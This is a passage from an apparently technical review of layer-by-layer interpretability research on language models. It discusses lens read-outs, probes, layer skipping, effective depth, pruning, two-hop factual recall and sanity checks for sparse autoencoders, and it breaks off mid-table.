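The results on facts are better evidence, since few of the answers are among the most common words. In three-token answers such as "New York City", Pythia-6.9B reached the first token at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. The model may also have worked out part of the answer while processing the earlier tokens, in which case attention only has to retrieve it. When the models gave wrong answers, later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers, but, unlike with correct answers, multi-token answers did not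 take more layers than one-token answers.

When a question has a fixed set of possible answers, that set emerges in earlier layers than the choice between them. Gupta and colleagues used four such tasks, including exam questions with the options A to D and film reviews to label as positive or negative, and put four solved examples in each prompt. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and their order kept changing in the second half. On average, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" for the reviews until the last layer.

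They checked this with a causal intervention that doesn't use a lens. While the model was answering an exam question, they replaced the vector at the final position with the one from a film review at the same layer. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, presumably because later attention layers could get the letters from the solved examples. When they did it in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, except in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" or a lower-case letter often took one of the top places. The experiment is good evidence for when the model settles on a set of options, but it doesn't show when the model chooses among them.

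### Concept depth

Predicting the next word mixes many kinds of difficulty, so Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared whole tasks in *Exploring Concept Depth*. Using nine datasets, they trained linear probes on every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models with 18 to 40 layers each. They concluded that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers.

To rank the datasets, they asked three chat models to answer the same questions and averaged the accuracies. The table lists the datasets from hardest to easiest by this measure, followed by the accuracy of the probes at several relative depths in Gemma-7B (all in per cent):

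| Dataset | Chat models | Layer 1 | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip: is the coin still heads up? | 59.2 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 57.0 |
| CommonClaim: is the statement true? | 64.9 | 73.7 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| Sarcasm: is the headline sarcastic? | 66.0 | 72.3 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 86.2 |
| StrategyQA: questions that combine facts | 69.7 | 51.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 60.4 |
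| Counterfact: is the statement true? | 71.3 | 49.6 | 69.6 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| HateEval: is the comment hate speech? | 76.4 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 82.0 |
| STSA: is the film review positive? | 91.2 | 66.8 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Cities: is the city in this country? | 92.0 | 59.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| IMDb: is the film review positive? | 93.8 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 93.8 |

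Jin and colleagues call Coinflip, StrategyQA and Counterfact complex and the other six datasets easy. A dataset counts as easy if probes do well on it in early or middle layers, so it is circular to say that complex datasets need deeper layers. The chat models did worse on CommonClaim and Sarcasm, which are labelled easy, than on StrategyQA.

The number of possible answers can't explain the differences, because every question has two. Accuracy could explain some of them. Jin and colleagues count a concept as grasped once a probe reaches 70 per cent accuracy. If the best probe for one dataset reaches 73 per cent and the best for another reaches 94, the first will tend to cross 70 in a later layer, even if both improve at the same pace.

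Measuring where each probe first reaches 95 per cent of its own best score, as Masarczyk and colleagues did for image networks, removes this effect. Among the depths in the table, probes first reach that threshold at 67 per cent for Coinflip and StrategyQA, 50 per cent for Counterfact, and 25 per cent or less for the rest. So probes on the three "complex" datasets approach their best scores later in Gemma-7B, regardless of how high those scores are. It is less clear whether difficulty is the cause. Single words often reveal the tone of a review, whereas the coin question is a parity problem that requires the model to combine several statements. Coinflip also has only 500 examples, so its scores are noisy.

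Accuracy is misleading on CommonClaim. The probe is 73.7 per cent accurate at layer 1, but its F1 score, which is low when a classifier rarely identifies the target class, is only 0.05 out of 1. The probe must be giving nearly every statement the more common label. A fairer measure is how often it scores a randomly chosen example of one class above a randomly chosen example of the other. This rises from 61 per cent at layer 1 to 75 per cent at half depth, so the answer becomes easier to read after the first layer, and the task no longer looks solved there.

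Jin and colleagues also report a "converging point" for each dataset and find that it usually comes earlier in larger models. They define it as the greatest relative depth at which accuracy differs by less than 3 per cent from the previous layer's accuracy. Taken literally, this definition would usually give one of the last layers, so the early values they report must come from some other rule.

Jin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that didn't rely on comparing different datasets. They put a meaningless string such as "aaa" in front of each text and probed Gemma-2B again on film reviews and sarcastic headlines. Accuracy then rose at later layers. The labels and texts were otherwise the same, so this is clearer evidence that harder inputs can take more layers, although it comes from one small model.

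### Facts late, reasoning everywhere?

In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023), Chen, Wu and colleagues tested every layer of LLaMA 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers on multiple-choice questions. They grouped the tasks by type and didn't rank them by difficulty. An answer counted as correct if the layer gave it a higher probability than any of the alternatives. The table shows accuracy in the 32-layer model, in per cent:

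| Task | Average number of answers | Guessing | Layer 1 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 9.7 | about 10 | 3.8 | 39.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 57.9 |
| Maths problems, wrong answers contain calculation errors | 3 | 33 | 8.4 | 21.9 | 24.6 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| Maths problems, wrong answers contain reasoning errors | 4.9 | about 20 | 44.8 | 49.3 | 52.1 | 42.2 | 47.0 |
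| Logical reasoning | 4 | 25 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge and calculation are mostly in the upper layers, while even the lowest layers can reason to some extent. Accuracy on factual questions rises from 4 to 58 per cent across the layers. The number of possible answers affects accuracy in the lowest layers, but it can't explain the rise, because the questions are the same at every layer. Accuracy on calculations with five- or six-digit numbers also rises late, usually peaking a few layers before the last.

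The claim about reasoning is much weaker. In logical reasoning, the 32-layer model scores below the guessing level at every layer. In the maths problems, layer 1 scores far above guessing on one set and far below it on the other, which suggests that the correct answers differ from the wrong ones in some superficial way. Length is an obvious candidate, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers therefore tend to get lower probabilities, and the formula Chen and colleagues give doesn't correct for this.

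They don't describe a separate translation for each layer, of the kind the tuned lens uses. If they applied the output step directly, the early layers' low scores on facts may have the same cause as the rare words that the logit lens produces. Jin and colleagues' probes distinguished true statements about cities from false ones 93 per cent of the time a quarter of the way through the 32-layer model. That task is easier than choosing among ten answers, but the result shows that at least some factual information can be read well before the upper layers.

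In another test, Chen and colleagues translated only the correct answers to the maths problems into other languages, and accuracy fell with depth. They suggest that the lower layers preserve features that languages share. But the questions and wrong answers were still in English, and a layer that is better at predicting the next word should assign a higher probability to English text after an English question. It could therefore score a wrong English answer above a correct French one because of the language rather than the maths.

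### Why the middle layers often do best

In most rows of the Gemma-7B table, the last layer isn't the best. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared every layer of several transformers and of Mamba, a language model without attention, on 32 embedding tasks. These tasks represent each text as a single vector and use the vectors to classify, group or rank texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, by an average of 2 to 16 per cent depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle.

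If researchers pick the best of several dozen layers after seeing the scores, it will usually beat the last layer just by chance. Chance could explain gains of 2 per cent, but hardly 16, and it wouldn't explain why the best layer is repeatedly near the middle.

Skean and colleagues attribute the advantage to compression, which they measure with the entropy of a text's token vectors. This entropy is the logarithm of an effective dimension like Janik and Witaszczyk's, but it uses each direction's share of the vectors' total squared length instead of its share of the variance. If four tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If all four are the same, it is 0. In Pythia, the entropy drops in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. The drop grows during training and is larger in bigger models. On this account, the middle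 layers have discarded irrelevant detail but haven't yet specialised in predicting the next word.

This may still be compatible with the peak in dimension that Cheng and colleagues found in the early and middle layers of language models. Cheng and colleagues compared different texts, using one vector for each, while Skean and colleagues compared the tokens within a single text. If attention gives every token in a text much the same information about its context, the tokens' vectors become more alike while those of different texts remain distinct.

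Image models provide some support for the explanation. In four vision transformers that don't generate images piece by piece, probe accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image as a language model predicts the next word, entropy dropped and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the compression. But BERT, which predicts hidden words using the text on both sides of them, has high entropy throughout, and its intermediate layers still beat its last one. Mamba's entropy is also fairly flat. Compression in the middle can't be the whole explanation. Specialisation near the output may be enough on its own, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that features there mainly promote particular tokens.

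In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied how models work out a task from examples in the prompt. They represent what is specific to each task with a task vector, which is the average vector for that task minus the average over all tasks. They report that in 12 pretrained models, task representations are concentrated in a band of layers around the middle. This is consistent with the depth at which Gupta and colleagues see the valid options gathered at the top of the ranking.

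The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), researchers who probed models for sentiment, or changed it by adding a vector to a layer, got the strongest effects in the middle layers. But the main proofs that training produces such directions cover only the last layer, because they assume that the next-token probabilities come directly from multiplying a layer's vector by the output weights, which isn't true of any earlier layer. The proofs therefore don't explain why linear structure should be stronger in the middle of the network.

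The best layer also differs between tasks, and there may not be a single best one. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, propose a method that combines several layers:

1. Fit a linear probe to every layer on a small set of labelled examples, and pick the layer with the best score.
2. Remove from the other layers whatever the chosen layer already contains.
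3. Pick the layer whose remaining part best predicts the errors that are left.
4. Repeat until there are as many layers as desired.

They report that this consistently outperforms standard methods such as using the last layer alone, with larger gains in deeper models. In an image model they tested on photographs of cars, the chosen layers had their variance spread over many directions, partly because the score rewards an even spread as well as low error. This result also shows that useful layers need not be compressed in every sense. The spread here is between inputs, whereas Skean and colleagues measured it between the tokens of one text.

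### When an answer becomes legible

A read-out finds the first layer at which a particular method can recover the answer, but the model may have computed it earlier. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs on each square were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth layer, because the model stored the same information relative to whose turn it was.

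A model can also hold the answer at another position in the text. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network, for example, can already hold the next step of a long path at a comma. A lens applied to the last position would miss that step until the last layers moved it there.

A reading can also suggest that the model has reached an answer earlier than it has. "The" can rank highest at layer 1 before the model has taken in the context that makes it correct. A trained probe can also learn to do part of the computation itself, which control tasks are meant to detect. Skipping the later layers can show whether the final answer still depends on them. This matters for the film reviews because the tuned lens, on average, ranks "positive" first until the last layer of Pythia-6.9B, even though earlier layers may already contain most of the evidence for "negative".

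## Language models: what happens when layers are removed or altered

Researchers skip layers, overwrite vectors or switch off parts of a layer to test whether a language model still needs its later layers once a lens can read the answer. Their results seem to conflict with the lens read-outs. Gupta and colleagues found that the model's prediction settles in later layers for words that are hard to predict than for easy ones, but researchers who skipped layers found no sign that the model uses more layers for harder problems.

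### Skipping a layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deep language models build on results from earlier layers or only spread the same work over more layers. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most measurements on ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

Skipping a layer is simple in a transformer, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. With hₛ for the vector that enters layer s, they set

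hₛ₊₁ = hₛ

so that layer s adds nothing, and let the rest of the model run. If a later layer l normally adds Δₗ and now adds Δ′ₗ, its dependence on layer s is

relative change = ‖Δₗ − Δ′ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose layer 50 normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when layer 20 is missing. The difference is (0, 3), so the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. A value near 0 would mean that layer 50 does the same thing with or without layer 20. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all positions and problems, in case some late layers matter only rarely.

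In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but changed the model's output about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but make little use of one another's output.

The vector at each position is used to predict the next token, and attention can also pass its contents to later positions. To isolate this second use, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Layers in the second half of the model, apart from a few at the very top, showed almost no effect. These layers don't seem to compute intermediate results that later tokens reuse.

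The size and direction of each layer's addition to the residual stream also change near the middle. Relative to the length of the residual stream, the additions stay fairly steady in the first half, then drop sharply, most of all in the attention part, before growing again in the last few layers. The residual stream gets longer as layers add to it, but this can't explain a sharp drop. If every layer added a vector of equal length in an unrelated direction, the relative size would shrink by only about 1 per cent between layers 40 and 41. Through much of the first half, the additions point partly against the residual stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing features. After the middle, they point partly along it, which strengthens what is already there. The logit lens begins to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

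The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results, as did a 70B version trained to follow instructions. But the early layers of Qwen 3 32B seemed to collect information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model began to combine this information only around layer 40.

### The depth score

If harder problems need longer chains of dependent steps, the later layers should become more important as problems get harder. Csordás and colleagues summarised this in a depth score, the average layer index weighted by importance:

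d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the importance of layer l, meaning the average effect that skipping it has on later layers at later positions. Take a model with four layers and three possible problems:

| | Importance of layers 1 to 4 | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20/10 = 2 |
| Hard problem that relies on later layers | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 30/10 = 3 |
| Hard problem that relies more on every layer | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 40/20 = 2 |

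They calculated the score for MATH, a set of maths problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain together a known number of facts, or hops. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of hops. The score stayed roughly flat across difficulty levels and numbers of hops, including in the smaller Llama and Qwen 3 models.

A test on twenty examples could miss a small shift. As the last row of the table shows, the score also stays the same if a hard problem makes every layer more important, although plots of the individual layers showed no trend either. A bigger limitation is that the score counts only effects on later positions, so a late layer that helps predict only the next token adds almost nothing to it. The flat result is therefore good evidence that harder problems don't lead these models to compute reusable results in later layers,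 but weaker evidence about the computation behind each single prediction.

Another test, residual erasure, replaces one token's vector at one layer with an average vector to show how deep into the network the model still needs information from that token. If a model worked through a sum one operation at a time, the numbers for later operations should matter until later layers than those for earlier operations. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers in an example problem mattered until about the middle of the network and then stopped mattering at the same point. The result for a two-hop question was less clear. Qwen 3 models needed the tokens for more layers, but again the number of layers was the same for every step of the problem.

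### Effective depth by three measures

Effective depth is the number or share of layers that do substantial work. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in three ways:

- **Direction:** the layer where additions stop pointing against the residual stream and start pointing along it.
- **Divergence:** the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
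- **Overlap:** the layer where the five highest-ranked tokens of the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 30 per cent.

They applied these to Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers on three tasks: HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K, and AIME24, a demanding maths contest for high-school students. They also tested versions that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from examples by the model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers:

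| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Direction | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | Divergence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| | Overlap | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Reasoning-trained 14B | Direction | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | Divergence | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| | Overlap | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Direction | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | Divergence | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
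| | Overlap | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models underuse their depth, and that the share of layers they use hardly depends on model size, reasoning training or task difficulty. The evidence is clearest for reasoning training. On AIME24, reasoning-trained models have the same effective depth, by the direction measure, as the corresponding base models at three sizes, and one layer more at the smallest.

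How much depth the models underuse depends on the measure. On GSM8K, 35 per cent of the 14B model's layers lie beyond its effective depth when measured by direction, but only 4 per cent do when measured by overlap. The researchers acknowledge that the two logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. For the smallest reasoning-trained model on GSM8K, the divergence measure gives a share of 0.07, while the other two give 0.61 and 0.86.

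The direction measure also shows a small difference between tasks. Effective depth was greater on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models, by up to four layers, and it was never smaller. Compared with GSM8K, effective depth on AIME24 was greater in three models and smaller in four. Effective depth therefore seems to differ between everyday text and maths, but not between easy and hard maths. By the divergence measure, however, the 32B models had a slightly lower effective depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag.

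### More layers, smaller steps

Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 language models on a public leaderboard, deeper models performed better even after accounting for width. To see whether the extra layers do something new, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. They trained 1,344 maps, one for each pairing of a layer from one model with a layer from the other, and measured each map's error relative to the length of the target vector.

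Layers at equal relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads a similar process over more layers, as CKA comparisons also suggested for ResNets. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models. Both models also start from the same tokens and learn to predict similar text, so their early layers would tend to match each other anyway, as would their late layers. The best match for a layer can also lack much of what that layer contains.

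*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* supports the same view. Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the vector in the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, and most of the middle layers turned it by much less. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the middle layers all turned the vector by similar amounts. The other 0.4 per cent hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Compositional assembly predicts that simple inputs stop changing early, but almost no tokens did. In deeper Pythia models, the average turn was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

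This leaves two of their three regimes: ensemble averaging, and procedural assembly, in which the layers follow a smooth path in small steps. Neighbouring layers mostly added vectors in unrelated directions, which speaks against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues also studied how a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls with size:

loss = a/width^α + b/depth^β + c/data^γ + constant

Fitting this formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained at many sizes, gave β = 1.2 ± 0.3. If β is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that comes from limited depth.

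Ensemble averaging predicts this value. When ℓ layers make estimates with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ. If the layers instead followed a smooth path, β would be 3 once training has converged, because smaller steps follow a curve much more accurately.

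Experiments on small residual networks confirmed both predictions. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When the layers of the 128-layer network all had different random weights, β was close to 1. When its layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, β was close to 1 early in training and rose to 3 only after enough training. A β near 1 alone therefore doesn't prove that language models average, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern.

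A model could also average within groups of layers that do different jobs. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", Pythia-12B should continue with "Seattle". Liu and colleagues corrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, then restored one intermediate vector at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seemed to retrieve facts about the Space Needle and a later one that seemed to pick out the city that fits "downtown". If a deeper model just has more layers in each group, averaging would still lower the loss, even though the groups work in sequence. Liu and colleagues' statistics can't rule out this coarser kind of compositional assembly.

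### An exception: models trained on arithmetic

Some small transformers use later layers for later steps of a calculation, so the flat depth scores don't show a limit of transformers as such. Csordás and colleagues found this in four examples when they applied residual erasure to small models they had trained from scratch on arithmetic problems. The result agrees with the tree network, which learned to climb one connection per layer.

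The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a type of transformer whose layers share weights, so an operation learned for one layer is also available in others. It was stronger still when the model learned to predict only the answers, not the questions. The numbers in a question are unpredictable, and the researchers suggest that models that also learn to predict the questions spend capacity representing this uncertainty. On problems with longer multiplications and divisions than those in training, learning to predict only the answers raised accuracy from 41 to 48 per cent in the standard transformer and from 36 to 63 per cent in MoEUT.

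Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the same problems did much less. In Llama 3.2 3B, the later layers became more important only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. How a model learns from ordinary text may therefore matter more than its number of layers, but the evidence is weak because it comes from manually inspecting a few examples.

### What pruning breaks

Pruning means removing parts of a trained model, usually to make it cheaper to run. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers did little harm to its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but did more harm to its performance on maths. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such results depend heavily on how the model is scored. They removed one layer at a time from Llama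 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU. When the model was scored on whether it gave the correct option the highest probability, only the earliest layers mattered. When it had to generate its answer, removing middle and late layers also did considerable damage.

The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on HellaSwag depended mostly on the early layers. In a task that requires looking up the value stored under a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing any later layer made almost no difference. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, Qwen3-8B was highly sensitive to the removal of layers 6, 23 and 35, with accuracy falling by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Removing any one of certain attention heads in layer 35, the last layer, lowered accuracy by about 60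 points.

Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies heavily on middle and deep layers, but their results for Llama 3.1 8B only partly support this. When prompts asked for written-out reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K was most sensitive to early and middle layers, and the late layers mainly had a stabilising role.

Slight damage to a model also has a larger effect on long answers. Suppose a model without one of its late layers still has a 99 per cent chance of producing an acceptable token at each step. It then has only about a 37 per cent chance of writing a 100-token solution without an unacceptable token, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one comparison. A late layer can therefore be essential for writing out a solution even if it does no reasoning. This reconciles the pruning results with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found that late layers matter for each prediction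 but pass little on to later layers and tokens.

Removing part of a layer can improve a model's accuracy. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, disabled the attention part of one layer at a time in LLaVA-Next, a 32-layer model that answers questions about images. On 54.1 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark, disabling some layer raised accuracy by more than 5 per cent. With 32 layers to choose from, a few gains will occur by chance, but two other results suggest that the benefit is real. Tasks requiring similar skills responded to the same layers, and accuracy still improved when a small sample of examples was used to choose which layer to disable. The effect also depends on which part of the layer is removed, since disabling the MLP part of a single layer often made the output incoherent.

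### Two facts in a row

Questions that chain two facts test more directly whether a model assembles its answer from parts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model that works in steps must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions and looked inside six models for both the intermediate and the final answer. They discarded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out "Imagine" or "the performer of".

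To find the names, they used a method called Patchscopes. It takes a vector from one layer and inserts it into a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. The model then continues the text, and if it names John Lennon, the vector counts as containing him. The table shows the average layer at which each name first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly:

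| Model | Layers | First answer (Lennon) | Final answer (Ono) | Final answer, relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 0.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 0.38 |

The first answer appeared at the last token of "Imagine", and the final answer at the end of the prompt. The order is the same in all six models, as one would expect if the second step uses the result of the first. But the averages include only cases where Patchscopes found the name, which were between 46 and 75 per cent of cases for the first answer. The method may also place the first answer too early, because after the researchers insert a vector into an early layer while the model processes the new prompt, many layers remain in which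 the model could finish identifying who performed "Imagine".

How information moves between the two positions is less certain. In three of the six models, Ono became readable at the end of the prompt before Lennon did, on average. That would be odd if the model always had to bring Lennon's name there before looking up his wife.

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it gave both of the required facts correctly when asked for each separately. They suspected that the model had computed the first answer too late, when the remaining layers no longer contained the second fact. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that more layers could process it. In up to 66 per cent of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is causal evidence that the second step needs to start early enough. The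 figure is an upper bound because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and finding that pair requires knowing the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar sequence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers could identify and alter an internal step that represents Texas before the model gives "Austin". Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. The steps they trace therefore belong to this replacement model and are hypotheses to test by altering the original. The Dallas example shows that a large model can combine two facts within one pass, but not how often it does so.

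This is consistent with the finding that the second half of the layers mostly refines the prediction. In the table, both answers appear by about the middle of the network. Composition could happen in the first half, and the second half could then turn the result into precise probabilities.

### Why read-outs and interventions disagree

The disagreement may arise because an answer can be readable at one layer while the model still needs later layers. The tuned lens ranks a determiner such as "the" first at about layer 5 of Pythia-6.9B. Yet Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers of the Pythia models keep turning the vectors of nearly all tokens by similar amounts. Both can be true because later layers can change a word's probability, or prepare information for later tokens, without changing which word ranks first.

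Gupta and colleagues tried to confirm their read-outs by stopping the model early. At layer 10, the top-ranked token matched the final one almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But they again used the tuned lens to get the token, so this is mostly the same evidence as the read-outs.

An answer can also be readable well before the model uses it. In Llama 3 70B, Patchscopes found the final answer to two-hop questions at layer 31 on average. In about half of cases, at least one MLP addition clearly favoured the predicted token, and the first came at layer 68. A lens that counts an answer as present only when its token ranks first could therefore report a much later layer than Patchscopes for the same answer.

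Differences in method can't be the whole explanation, however, because Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens and still found little difference between easy and hard maths. Their definition of difficulty was closer to that of Csordás and colleagues. Both groups compared whole problems, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared types of word, and the solutions to easy and hard problems contain much the same types of word. Suppose function words settle at layer 5 and content words at layer 20. If 40 per cent of the words in both solutions are function words, the average is layer 14 for both, however much harder one problem is. Word type can therefore strongly affect depth even if problem level has no effect. The work on concept depth compared the layers at which probes can solve whole classification tasks.

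Writing out a solution could also hide a problem's difficulty. Each written token involves another pass through the layers, so a hard problem may need a longer text instead of more layers per token. The reasoning-trained models fit this explanation well, since they are better at hard problems but have about the same effective depth as the models they came from. It would also explain why the depth score stays flat on MATH, where solutions usually spell out their intermediate steps.

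It doesn't explain the flat result on MQuAKE as easily, because those answers are short and leave little room for intermediate steps. How the questions were chosen may matter more there. Csordás and colleagues used random examples, which could include questions that the model got wrong or answered by a shortcut, while Biran and colleagues removed questions with shortcuts they could detect and separated correct from incorrect answers. The depth score would also miss a second step that happens at the end of the prompt and affects only the next token.

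Questions that require longer chains of facts could help distinguish between these possibilities. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a two-hop question appears about five layers after the answer to the first hop. If each further hop took another five layers, the answer to a four-hop question would appear at around layer 23 of 32, well into the second half of the model, which seems to do little except refine predictions. Researchers would have to measure this at the position that produces the answer, using questions that the model answers correctly and without shortcuts.

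## Control experiments and the limits of layer-by-layer analysis

An interpretability method can show a difference between layers, or between easy and hard tasks, that has little to do with what the network learned. To check for this, researchers apply the method to cases where they know what it should find: networks with random weights, meaningless labels, and networks trained on tasks the researchers designed. They also repeat the analysis to see whether the result changes. Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similarity measures have each done badly on at least one of these checks, although their defenders often dispute what that means.

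### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model to versions with random weights. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and another used the model's weights from before training. As another control, they replaced every token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the SAEs had no consistent token information to find.

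A language model described each SAE feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts had activated the feature. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, where Heap and colleagues tested every fourth layer, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. In the models with 70 to 410 million parameters, scores generally fell with depth, whether or not the model had been trained. A trend in this score across layers is therefore weak evidence about what the layers have learned.

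Random layers can produce features that are easy to describe, such as one at layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B that responded to the word "trainers". This happens because random layers pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and the entries of z are their strengths. A random layer with weights W turns x into Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same few features in different directions.

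Heap and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, and this measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Entropy is 0 if a feature responds to only one token and higher the more evenly it responds to many. It rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, where features in later layers were no more complex than those in early layers. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

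This only partly supports the view that later layers hold more abstract features, because entropy is calculated from tokens rather than meanings, so a feature for punctuation marks would also have high entropy. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE may be describing a random network faithfully, since preserving the structure of the input is a simple kind of computation. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

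### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained some SAEs with fixed random decoder directions and others with a random encoder in which only the thresholds could change. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

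The table gives their results for one common type of SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature classifies texts, for example by sentiment or language. Editing measures whether altering features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

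| Model and layer | Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Soft-frozen | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 of 26 | Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
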